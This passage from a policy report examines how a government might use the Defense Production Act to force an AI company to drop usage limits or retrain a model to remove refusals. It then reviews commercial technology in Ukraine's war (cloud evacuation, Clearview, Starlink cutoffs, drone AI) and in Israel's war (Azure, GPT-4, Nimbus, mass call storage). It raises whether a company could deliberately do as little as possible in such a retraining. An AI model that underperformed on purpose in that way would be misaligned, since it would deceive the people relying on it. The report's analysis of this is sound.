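Here the government would argue that it wants nothing new, because the model's weights and capabilities would stay the same and only some contract clauses would disappear. The government could take either of two legal routes.

One option is a rated order that leaves out the restrictions. The company could refuse on the ground that the buyer rejects its regularly established terms, and the government would then need the Commerce Department to overrule that ground. Even then, the statute lets the president require "acceptance and performance" of a contract to secure priority, but does not say that he may write the contract's terms.

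The other route is allocation, where the words "upon such conditions" seem broad enough to cover this kind of demand. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has studied the provision and is unimpressed by its breadth. Rozenshtein quotes him calling it the sort of language that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Presidents have barely used the power since the Korean War, so few rulings have narrowed or confirmed it.

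The company would argue that its limits are part of the service, and that the government is demanding a product that does not exist because nobody can buy the model without those limits. This argument would be weaker if the company had already relaxed its policy for other customers, because it would then be selling several versions and refusing one of them to the Pentagon. A company that wants to rely on this argument should therefore make few exceptions.

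It could also argue that allocation means dividing something scarce among users. The Korean War government had to choose between copper for shells and copper for houses, but one customer's unrestricted use of a model takes only some computing time from others. Chips, however, are scarce. The Institute for Law & AI says the government could conceivably allocate them only to companies that meet certain requirements, though it considers this use unprecedented and unlikely. If a president did try it, making access to chips conditional on military terms could put more pressure on an AI company than a direct order would.

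Another issue is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they accept that a statute grants a power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein links it to the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs. The government has a stronger case here than it had on tariffs, since Congress plainly meant this act to let presidents direct industry. But Congress in 1950 was not thinking about whether a supplier may forbid the use of its product in autonomous weapons, and the act does not mention the subject.

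Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has analyzed how the act applies to AI, thinks that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees but believes that the breadth of the allocation language favors the government. That seems a fair reading of the text alone, but a court that also considered how presidents have used the power for 70 years could easily rule against the government.

### A model retrained to drop its refusals

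A model may refuse a request even after its maker has deleted the usage policy, because the refusal comes from training. The government might then order the company to retrain the model.

The government's best textual argument for this demand is the act's definition of services, which includes the development of a critical technology item. Retraining a model could count as development. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have also maintained that the act can force companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. Baker doubts this, writing that if Congress had intended such a requirement, it "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The regulation supports him, at least by default, because it lets a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. A retrained model looks much more like a new item than an unchanged model under a new contract does.

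The closest precedents concern locked iPhones. After a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI obtained an order telling Apple to write software that would disable security features on an attacker's phone. Apple objected that the government could not force it to undermine its own product, and that making it write code was compelled speech. The FBI dropped the case in March 2016 after it got into the phone another way. While that case was pending, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drug case, even though Apple could already extract data from a phone that old. He concluded that the government wanted authority that "Congress chose not to confer".

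Both cases rested on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of powers they already have. The Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies directly, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. The Brooklyn ruling came from a magistrate judge and never reached an appeals court, and the California case ended without a final decision. The cases would be useful to an AI company mainly for their reasoning that a general power to demand help does not obviously include a power to make a company build something it considers harmful.

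The company could also argue under the First Amendment that its decisions about what a model will say are editorial choices, and that an order to reverse them would make it express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some curation by social media platforms is protected expression, but several justices were unsure how far this protection went. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether it would still apply if a platform's owners handed the decisions to an AI tool. The government could reply that nobody would mistake a targeting summary on a classified network for the opinion of the company that trained the model. That reply is strong for a version that only the military sees, but it would be much weaker if the order changed the model that everyone uses.

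The practical problems may matter as much as the legal ones. The act does not cover employment contracts, so engineers who objected could resign, and the government might find few other people who understood the model well enough to retrain it. Success would also be hard to define. If a retrained model still answered few military questions, as EdgeRunner's version of gpt-oss-20b did, inspectors would have no test comparable to measuring a tank's armor that could show whether the company had tried its best or done as little as it could.

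### Threats and court orders

Rozenshtein reports that Bullock thinks a company would probably comply with a formal order under protest, because refusal carries criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days. In 1952 the steel companies won a ruling after three weeks.

Three weeks would be soon enough for a court to stop a retraining, since the company would still be gathering data and testing the result. It might be too late to keep a usage policy in force. Once a company drops its restrictions under protest, officers can ask the model the forbidden questions that same afternoon, and a later victory in court would not undo what they did with the answers. A judge would therefore have more reason to act quickly when the government demands a change to the usage policy, although that looks like a smaller intrusion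 than retraining.

A government may not need to issue the order. Baker observes that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reports that the Pentagon raised the act during its negotiations with Anthropic but never invoked it. That left the legal questions unresolved, so the next company threatened with the act will have no more case law to rely on than Anthropic had.

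### The act in December 2026

The act is in force in early December 2026, but most of its powers expire on December 11 unless Congress renews them. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. The president signed a stopgap funding law extending it again on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) replaces September 30 with December 11 and changes nothing else in the act, so it contains no provision on AI.

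At the end of November, Congress had nothing ready to replace the stopgap, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). On December 7, the Senate was still assembling a year-end package that might include the annual defense policy bill, while House leaders preferred a separate funding bill, according to *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026). Either could carry another extension.

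Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, so a long lapse is unlikely. Some of the act would stay in force during a short one. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that do not expire, including the protection for companies that comply with orders, the rules on voluntary agreements and the review of foreign investment. An earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, spanned the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush kept priority orders going under other laws, including the same section of the 1948 draft law that Truman had chosen not to use. That section is still in force and allows the government to seize a plant whose owner refuses an order. But it covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces, a phrase that fits physical goods such as shells much better than access to an AI model.

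The main proposal for a longer renewal is the DPA Modernization Act, which the House Committee on Financial Services approved 41–0 in April 2026. It would extend the DPA to September 2031. Presidents could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, whereas now they need only consider an order necessary or appropriate for defense. The change may restrain them less than it appears to, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are already in force. In June Representative Warren Davidson proposed attaching the Modernization Act to the defense policy bill. His *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) would also delete "or appropriate" from section 4511(a), so that the president would have to find an order necessary. It would raise the maximum fine for violating Title I from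 $10,000 to $100,000, which is still trivial for a large AI company.

The bill mentions AI only in passing. It would create a subcommittee on emerging technology to study how AI and five other fields affect national defense. In March the same House committee had voted 25–16 against an amendment from Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley. The amendment would have barred agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm Americans (Nextgov, *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*, 2026). Liccardo presented it as protection for developers who build in safeguards (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture*, 2026). It dealt with retaliation, so even if it had passed, the government could still have tried to compel a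 sale under Title I.

A less noticed clause, which could matter more to AI companies, would let the president "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. The Congressional Research Service points out that the bill does not define "relevant". If AI models counted as critical technologies, a president might use the clause to set aside the regulation that lets a company refuse an order for something it does not sell. But Davidson's text would also require agencies spending money under the act to buy commercial off-the-shelf software unless none met their requirements or was practical to procure. An agency that wanted a specially retrained model would then have to explain why the ordinary one would not do.

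## Commercial technology in Ukraine in 2022

Within three weeks of Russia's invasion on February 24, 2022, Ukraine had obtained cloud storage, satellite internet and face recognition from American companies. The companies helped voluntarily, and Ukraine had no power to issue them a priority order. They gave most of the help free at first, and allied governments later paid for some of it. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, arranged much of the help and made his best-known request on Twitter.

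| Date in 2022 | Days after the invasion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | −7 | Parliament passes a law on cloud services |
| February 24 | 0 | Amazon staff and Ukraine's ambassador in London list the records to save |
| February 26 | 2 | Fedorov asks for Starlink, and SpaceX activates it the same day |
| February 27 | 3 | Amazon's storage devices reach Ukraine |
| February 28 | 4 | Fedorov shows the first Starlink terminals in Ukraine |
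| March 12 | 16 | The cabinet permits foreign clouds; the defense ministry starts using Clearview AI |
| March 15 | 19 | Parliament votes to allow state registers abroad during martial law |
| March 27 | 31 | The press reports that Ukraine is using Starlink for drone strikes |

### Moving government data abroad

Ukraine kept its population register, land records and tax files on servers in government buildings, where a missile could destroy them. Since December 15, 2021, it had also banned processing legally protected personal data in clouds outside the country. Legislators had added the ban to a bill on public registers between its first and second readings, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2021) thought the authorities had meant the ban to cover only the registers. A day after the ban took effect, parliament voted to repeal it, but the speaker had not signed the repeal by mid-January 2022.

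Article 11 of the Verkhovna Rada's law of February 17, *Про хмарні послуги* ("On Cloud Services"), forbids public bodies to process state registers on cloud hardware abroad. Yet Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* and Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) both credit the law with letting the government move its data out. The law did remove the separate ban on personal data, but only from September 16, 2022, according to a later analysis of the regulations, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Аналіз регуляторного впливу*. The Ombudsman of Ukraine objected on the day of the vote that the law left the protection of personal data in the cloud unsettled.

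The companies acted without waiting for the law to change. On the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell, who led Amazon's cloud work with governments, had lunch with the Ukrainian ambassador in London. *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) reports that they listed the most essential data by hand, including the population register and property, tax and education records. Amazon flew suitcase-sized storage devices, each able to hold 80 terabytes of encrypted data, from Dublin to Kraków, and Ukrainians carried them over the border.

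Legal permission to use foreign clouds came two weeks after the devices arrived. Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad* records that a cabinet resolution of March 12 gave this permission to state and local authorities. Parliament passed a law covering the registers on March 15, which applied during martial law and for six months afterward. But the Verkhovna Rada's newspaper published the law only on June 30, and it took effect the next day. By then Microsoft had already helped to move many of the central government's most important systems over ten weeks. Any protected records that left before March 12 therefore breached the ban, and most of the rest left under a cabinet resolution that conflicted with a statute.

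Obeying the ban would probably have done more harm. An early Russian missile strike hit a government data center, and Microsoft attributes the limited effect of such attacks partly to the move. Microsoft's contribution to the move was worth $107 million, and Amazon had spent about $75 million by December. Either company could have refused to help. Maxwell pointed out that Amazon had never invested in Russia, so it had no business there to lose.

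The March law required the government to return the registers to Ukraine within six months of the end of martial law, but a February 2025 resolution lets them stay abroad after the war, according to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*. More than 100 registers and other systems had moved by then. For three years, the state relied on suppliers that had not gone through its own vetting. Chambers' *Peculiarities of cloud service operations in Ukraine* explains that cloud companies could not complete the registration required by the 2022 law until February 2025, because the government had not approved the necessary rules and forms.

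*Wartime data evacuation* (Langlois, 2026) warns that a country that moves its data abroad to protect them can lose part of its control over them, since they may fall under foreign law. Data centers abroad can also be attacked, as the Iran war of 2026 showed.

### Clearview's face recognition

Clearview AI, a New York company, built its search engine to help police identify suspects. A user uploads a photograph of a face. The software converts the face into a set of numbers and compares them with numbers computed from billions of pictures the company has copied from public websites. It returns the closest matches, with links to the pages where they appeared, and the user decides whether any shows the same person.

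Hoan Ton-That, then chief executive of Clearview AI, offered the company's facial recognition service to Kyiv in a letter soon after the invasion. NDTV noted that Clearview had not offered it to Russia. Ukraine's defense ministry began using the service free of charge on March 12, according to Reuters' *Ukraine has started using Clearview AI’s facial recognition during war* (2022). The product needed little change, because a search for a soldier works the same way as a search for a burglar. It also happened to suit this war, because over 2 billion of its more than 10 billion images came from VKontakte, a Russian social network (ChannelNews, *Ukraine Begins Using Clearview AI Facial Recognition In Warfare*).

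The company proposed several uses, including checking people at roadblocks, exposing false stories and identifying the dead. Fedorov soon confirmed that Ukraine was identifying Russian soldiers killed in combat and tracing their families to inform them of the deaths (Dave and Trevelyan, 2022, *Ukraine uses facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers, minister says*).

By mid-April, less than two months after the invasion, more than 340 Ukrainian officials at five agencies had access to Clearview AI, a facial recognition search tool made for detectives. They had run over 8,600 searches, according to The Washington Post. The IT Army, a group of volunteer hackers who took direction from the government, said it had used the identifications to tell the families of 582 dead Russians, in some cases by sending photographs of the bodies. Ukrainian officials hoped this would turn Russians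 against the war. Stephanie Hare, a researcher on surveillance, called it classic psychological warfare and warned that it could turn the families against Ukraine instead.

Critics also worried about errors. Research for the US Department of Energy had found that decomposition makes face recognition less accurate, though Ton-That said his system worked even on damaged faces. A wrong match on a body could mean the wrong family is told their son is dead. At a checkpoint, it could get a civilian arrested or shot, and the soldier on duty has little time to look for other evidence. Ton-That said nobody should rely on Clearview alone to identify a person, and the company required users to enter a case number and a reason for each search. These entries gave investigators a record to check afterward but could not prevent a soldier from acting on a wrong match.

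Nobody in Clearview's database had agreed to be there, and objections about consent predate the war. Italy's privacy regulator announced a €20 million fine against the company three days before Ukraine began using the system. Britain's regulator fined it £7.5 million that May and ordered it to delete British residents' data, a decision Clearview was still contesting in October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's arguments that the technology does not monitor behavior and that a deletion order could end its business. None of these proceedings restricted what Ukraine could do with the system.

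Ukraine came to use the facial recognition system for much more than identifying dead enemy soldiers. By November 2023, according to Time magazine, more than 1,500 officials at 18 agencies had access to it and had run at least 350,000 searches. They used it to find children whom Russia had abducted and to identify Ukrainians accused of collaborating with the occupiers. A wrong match in a collaboration case could expose an innocent Ukrainian to prosecution, which is a different harm from misidentifying a dead enemy soldier. The reported figures do not include how many matches were wrong.

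### Starlink and the edge of coverage

Starlink is a satellite internet service from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. It isn't AI, but SpaceX controls it much as a developer controls a closed model, since it runs the network and can cut off an area or a customer. A little over 11 hours after Fedorov's public appeal, Musk announced that the service was active, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Says Starlink Satellite Internet is Now Active Over Ukraine* (2022). Fedorov thanked Ukraine's ambassador in Washington for quick decisions on authorization and certification, and Fortune (2022) inferred from this that the earlier obstacles had been administrative.

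A month later Ukraine was using Starlink to direct drone strikes. DW's *Ukraine using Starlink for drone strikes* (2022) described the arrangement as a public deal between a politician and a billionaire, with no governmental or parliamentary controls.

Some of the terminals did come with a written limit on their use. USAID, the American aid agency, and SpaceX together provided 5,175 terminals, according to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of USAID's Oversight of Starlink Terminals Delivered to Ukraine* (2025). SpaceX donated 3,667 and the agency bought the other 1,508, according to Babel's *USAID did not monitor Starlink terminals in Ukraine*. They were for hospitals, schools and other civilian services, and a draft transfer agreement prohibited "military use", as Bloomberg Government's *USAID Faulted for Oversight Gaps on Ukraine’s Starlink Terminals* (2025) reports.

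Nobody enforced the prohibition. USAID did not monitor how Ukraine used the terminals, and nearly half of the working ones ended up in areas that Russia fully or partly held, according to Reuters' *USAID failed to monitor uses of Musk's Starlink terminals sent to Ukraine* (2025). Those areas include parts of the front where Ukrainian troops were fighting, so Russia did not necessarily capture these terminals. Ukrainian officials have acknowledged using the terminals in military operations (Ukrinform, *US says Ukraine should not have used Starlink terminals on front lines*).

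SpaceX set its own limits on where Starlink worked, and Ukraine discovered one of them during an operation. In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones packed with explosives toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but they lost their connection and washed ashore. A year later Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Within days Isaacson corrected his account, writing that the Ukrainians had mistakenly thought coverage extended to Crimea and that Musk had declined to extend it.

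The correction means that Musk did not sabotage an attack already under way, but he still made the decision not to provide service in Crimea. He later said that American sanctions barred him from providing it without the government's approval. He also said he would have obeyed an order from the president, but none came.

In a separate incident that fall, Ukrainian troops lost Starlink coverage they already had. According to the Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025), three people familiar with the matter said Musk had a senior engineer cut service in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Drones lost their connections and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian official quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* blamed the blackout for the failure to encircle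 Russian troops at Beryslav, a town Ukraine later recaptured. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate.

### From goodwill to a contract

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink as a weapon. She accepted its use for military communications but objected to offensive uses such as controlling drones, and said SpaceX had taken steps to limit them. The distinction is hard to apply because the same connection can carry both a request for an ambulance and the coordinates of a target.

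Funding was a second source of uncertainty. In the fall of 2022 SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of the service, and Musk then said he would go on paying. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, but it withheld the terms for security reasons. A paying customer can insist on agreed coverage and notice of changes, which someone receiving the service for free can hardly do. But because the customer was the United States, the contract made Ukraine more dependent on the US government as well as less dependent on Musk. In February 2025 American negotiators who wanted access to Ukraine's minerals reportedly raised the possibility of cutting the service off, though Musk denied it.

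After the Crimea dispute, several American senators asked why a government official had not made the decision. Jack Reed, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that neither Musk nor anyone else outside government should have the final say on U.S. security (Fortune, 2023). In their dispute with Anthropic, Pentagon officials also said they feared giving a supplier a veto.

There is a case for leaving suppliers some discretion. In Ukraine hardly anyone else was checking how the army used these services, and a company that can refuse may stop a use that its own government has not considered. Isaacson judged that Musk was probably right to fear a major war. Supplier discretion can also help the defender. In February 2026, after Russia had fitted attack drones with Starlink terminals, SpaceX worked with Ukraine's defense ministry to block terminals that Ukraine had not registered.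 The companies also gave their help voluntarily. Lawfare describes their early decisions to defend Ukraine as pivotal, and firms might have hesitated if accepting a role had meant giving up any say in it.

Later events weaken the argument about escalation. On October 29, 2022, Ukraine attacked the fleet at Sevastopol with sea drones after all. Russia responded by suspending its participation in a grain export deal, but rejoined within days. One attack cannot prove that the fear was baseless, but it suggests that Musk had no special insight into how Russia would react.

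Ukraine faced two kinds of limit from SpaceX. One kind works as a safeguard because the user knows it in advance and can plan around it, as Shotwell's public objection to using Starlink for drone control at least allowed. The other kind, a decision an executive makes during a battle for reasons the commander cannot see, mainly endangers the defender.

A supplier's power to refuse military use also depends on whether it still runs the product after selling it. DJI, the Chinese maker of most of the world's consumer drones, suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 because it did not want its products used in combat. Both armies kept flying DJI drones bought through intermediaries.

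### Commercial AI in Ukrainian drones

Ukrainian developers have since put AI on the drones themselves. Jamming often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred meters before a target. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects the target on screen, and onboard software tracks it and steers the drone the rest of the way. The software runs on small, cheap computers. Developers often build it by retraining publicly available vision models on combat footage. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

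No supplier can withdraw a published model from a drone that already carries it, so Ukraine avoids the problem it had with Starlink. For the same reason, nobody outside the armed forces can limit how the model is used. In the usual design, a person still chooses the target, but that depends on the military's rules and the developer's choices, and a software update could change it.

Zavadska (2026) reports in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* that a training dataset open to NATO and Ukrainian users has gained more than 500,000 hours of drone video from the war. Models trained on this footage may recognize vehicles under camouflage or in smoke far better than models trained on ordinary photographs, but they will also reflect the terrain and equipment of this war.

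Companies now market control over military AI as a feature. On November 11, 2026, the German defense company Helsing unveiled Clarity, a platform for military data analysis that it presents as a European alternative to Palantir's. Helsing promises armed forces control over their data, AI models and operations, according to *Helsing launches European alternative to Palantir's military AI* (Laichter, 2026). A European army might trust a European supplier more than an American one, but it would still need to know whether the platform would keep working if Helsing stopped supporting it.

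## Commercial cloud and AI in Israel's war from October 2023

When Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages, the Israeli military was already renting computing power and AI from American companies under ordinary contracts. It had begun buying GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest language model, in August 2023. Israel therefore did not need to appeal to these companies on social media, as Ukraine had done.

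Cloud customers pay for the storage and processing they use in the supplier's data centers, and can usually increase that use without negotiating a new contract. The Israeli military increased its use within weeks of the war's start. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded its central computing unit, said in 2024 that the military had decided to "go outside, to the civilian world" because the ground invasion of Gaza in late October had exhausted the capacity of its own systems.

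### How much more the military used

Two investigations measured the increase. The Associated Press's *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) used internal documents, usage data, and interviews with current and former Israeli officials and company employees. A month earlier, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* drew on leaked records from the Israeli defense ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Azure, in the table below, is Microsoft's cloud platform.

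| What the military used | Compared with | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services on Azure, October 2023 | The month before the war | 7 times as much | +972 Magazine |
| AI services on Azure, March 2024 | The month before the war | 64 times | +972 Magazine |
| Microsoft and OpenAI models, March 2024 | Before the week leading up to the attack | Nearly 200 times | Mednick and colleagues |
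| Microsoft's servers, first two months of the war | Before the war | Up by almost two-thirds | Mednick and colleagues |
| Azure storage, first six months of the war | The previous four months | Up by 60% | +972 Magazine |
| Data held on Microsoft's servers, July 2024 | Before the attack | Doubled, to over 13.6 petabytes | Mednick and colleagues |

The multiples of 64 and nearly 200 describe the same month. Different baselines probably explain much of the gap, because the military used little commercial AI before the war, so a small change in the baseline changes the multiple a lot. Storage grew far less in percentage terms because the military already had a lot of data on Microsoft's servers.

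Translation made up about half of the AI services that the ministry bought from Microsoft in the first year of the war, and GPT-4 about a quarter. Much of the rest was software that turns speech into text or analyzes documents. Companies sell the same tools to call centers and law firms.

The military also paid for help fitting these services to its own systems. Between October 2023 and June 2024 the ministry spent $10 million on 19,000 hours of engineering support from Microsoft, enough for about a dozen full-time engineers. One intelligence officer said that Microsoft's developers had worked so closely with his unit, even before the war, that they seemed like soldiers in it.

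### What the figures show about targeting

The leaked records list the units that bought services but not what they did with them. A bill for translation, for example, doesn't show whether the text was a supply list or an intercepted call about a person the military wanted to kill. The buyers included the air force's Ofek unit, which manages databases of potential targets, and the military's legal corps. About a third of the AI purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet. +972 Magazine took this as a sign of combat or intelligence use. That is likely for some of the purchases, but armies also keep much of their routine secret work on isolated networks.

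Interviews link the commercial software to targeting, which the usage data do not. An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, texts and voice messages. He could then search the text for a conversation between two people, or for someone giving directions, and compare the result with the military's own targeting systems. In this account, officers chose whom to strike using information that the commercial software helped produce.

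Mistakes at this stage can be lethal. Another officer said he had seen targeting errors caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, is known to produce sentences that nobody spoke, though the usage data do not show which OpenAI models the military ran. The military says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, but an officer under pressure to produce targets quickly may skip the extra step of checking them against the original recording.

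The Israeli military told the Associated Press that AI produced more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy", and had often helped to minimize civilian casualties. It said that analysts and senior officers examined targets independently to comply with international law. But it declined to answer detailed questions about commercial AI, so outsiders cannot check its accuracy claim. Health ministries in Gaza and Lebanon had counted more than 50,000 deaths by February 2025. The growth in AI use does not show how many of those people would have lived without it.

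Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, called the investigation the first confirmation that armed forces were using commercial AI models directly in warfare. Whether translation counts as direct use is debatable, since translators in an intelligence unit don't fire weapons, though few people would call their work civilian.

### OpenAI's change of policy in January 2024

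In January 2024 OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms and allowed "national security use cases that align with our mission". It kept its rules against using its products to develop weapons, destroy property or harm people. On this report's scale for safeguards, the change counts as narrowing a limit.

The new wording clearly permitted some work for armed forces, such as defending their networks, but presumably not asking a model to list people to bomb. Translating intercepted calls is less clear-cut, since the person who runs the translation may not know whether it will lead to a strike.

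The Israeli military had already been buying GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure for about five months when OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. Microsoft maintains that its own terms govern what the ministry does with its services. OpenAI told reporters that it had no partnership with the Israeli military. That may well be accurate, but it also shows that a developer's usage policy achieves little if a reseller does not apply the same one. +972 Magazine pointed out that OpenAI made the change while Israel's use of GPT-4 was rising, but gave no evidence that one caused the other.

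AI companies loosened other limits over the next two years. In October 2024 OpenAI said it would consider working with security agencies in the United States and allied countries. In February 2025 Google removed from its public principles a pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes.

### Microsoft's contracts and Project Nimbus

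Microsoft has supplied the Israeli military for decades. Globes' *Defense Ministry signs 3-year agreement with Microsoft* describes an earlier framework agreement for office software, which the ministry financed mainly with American aid. Microsoft calls its present relationship with the ministry a standard commercial one. Like other customers, the ministry must therefore follow an acceptable use policy that forbids mass surveillance of civilians and a code of conduct that requires human oversight of AI. Microsoft can suspend customers that break these rules.

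In 2021, Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus to provide cloud and AI services to Israeli ministries, security agencies and military units. The contract has an initial term of seven years. Israel can extend it for up to 23 years, according to an internal Google report described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025).

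The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an Israeli overview of the contract, which says that "Adjusted Terms of Service" replace the suppliers' usual terms. Israel keeps the adjusted terms confidential. According to the overview, the government may "make any use of any service" in the suppliers' catalogs. A later investigation by +972 Magazine, the Hebrew outlet Local Call and the Guardian, republished in India by The Wire, found only three exceptions in a finance ministry analysis: Israel may not break its own laws, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

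The same investigation found that the contract forbids Google and Amazon to cut off or restrict Israel's service, even if Israel violates their policies or the policies change. A company that cut off or restricted service would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials had worried that a foreign court, or pressure from employees and shareholders, might lead a supplier to withdraw. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they accepted these terms.

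Officials also wanted to be told if a foreign court obtained Israel's data under an order that barred the supplier from telling its customer. The contract therefore requires the supplier to send a coded payment within 24 hours, with the amount based on the country's telephone code. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). Amazon replied that it has no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Google called any suggestion that it had evaded the law "categorically wrong", and Israel's finance ministry said the claim that it compels companies to break the law was baseless.

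In early 2021, before Google signed the contract, its staff warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the service, and that Israel might use it in ways that violated human rights. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired, advised withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. The Intercept reported that Google nevertheless made its full range of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defense ministry.

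Google has repeatedly said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. This is hard to reconcile with the published overview, and Google declined to discuss the wording. Google has also repeatedly said that the contract is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Its internal documents partly support this, since they assign classified work to a separate contract, but they also show that Nimbus covers unclassified work for the defense ministry and for Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency.

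Israel had a reasonable motive for these terms, since any defense ministry that depends on rented servers would want to rule out the kind of cutoff that Ukrainian troops reported with Starlink. But the same clauses prevent a supplier from acting on evidence of serious abuse. Google and Amazon had already given up the power to do so in peacetime, more than two years before the attack.

### Protests and Microsoft's first review

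Employees at Google and Microsoft were among the first to object. Google's staff had protested against Nimbus before the war, and a Microsoft group called No Azure for Apartheid demanded that the company end its military sales. The National's *Microsoft Gaza accusations* (2025) reports that a demonstrator interrupted Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, during a product presentation. In May 2025 a Microsoft engineer shouted down the chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's annual conference. Two months later, 60 investors holding $80 million of shares asked for a review of how Microsoft monitors customers who misuse its AI.

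Microsoft (2025) published its first findings on May 15, after an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm. It reported finding "no evidence to date" that the military had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. Fortune wrote that the statement appeared to be the company's first public acknowledgment of its deep involvement in the war. Microsoft also disclosed that in the weeks after October 7 it had given the Israeli government emergency help beyond its normal contract to find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.

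Microsoft admitted that the review had large gaps, since it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers and devices. It also could not see into the government cloud that Google and Amazon run for Israel. Its finding of no evidence therefore covered only part of the military's computing, and even there it had limited means of detecting any.

### The stored phone calls

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the project to Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit from 2021 to 2024. After a wave of stabbings in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services, he concluded that watching known suspects was not enough. Sariel wanted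 to keep everyone's calls, but the unit's own servers could hold only those of tens of thousands of suspects.

He met Nadella at Microsoft's headquarters in late 2021, and the company's engineers then worked with Unit 8200 to build a separate area for it within Azure. Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's data centers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the leaked documents do not show how much of it belonged to the unit.

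Unit 8200 had wanted the capability before the crisis, as the NSA had with telephone records, but Unit 8200 had also started building it. The war led to new uses for the system. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by detecting planned attacks. One officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the military wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it searched the recordings to find a reason.

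Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The Israeli military said it acted under legally supervised agreements and in accordance with international law. In a second statement to +972 Magazine after publication, it denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. That denial conflicts with Microsoft's confirmation in May that it sold cloud services to the defense ministry.

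### What Microsoft withdrew, and where the data went

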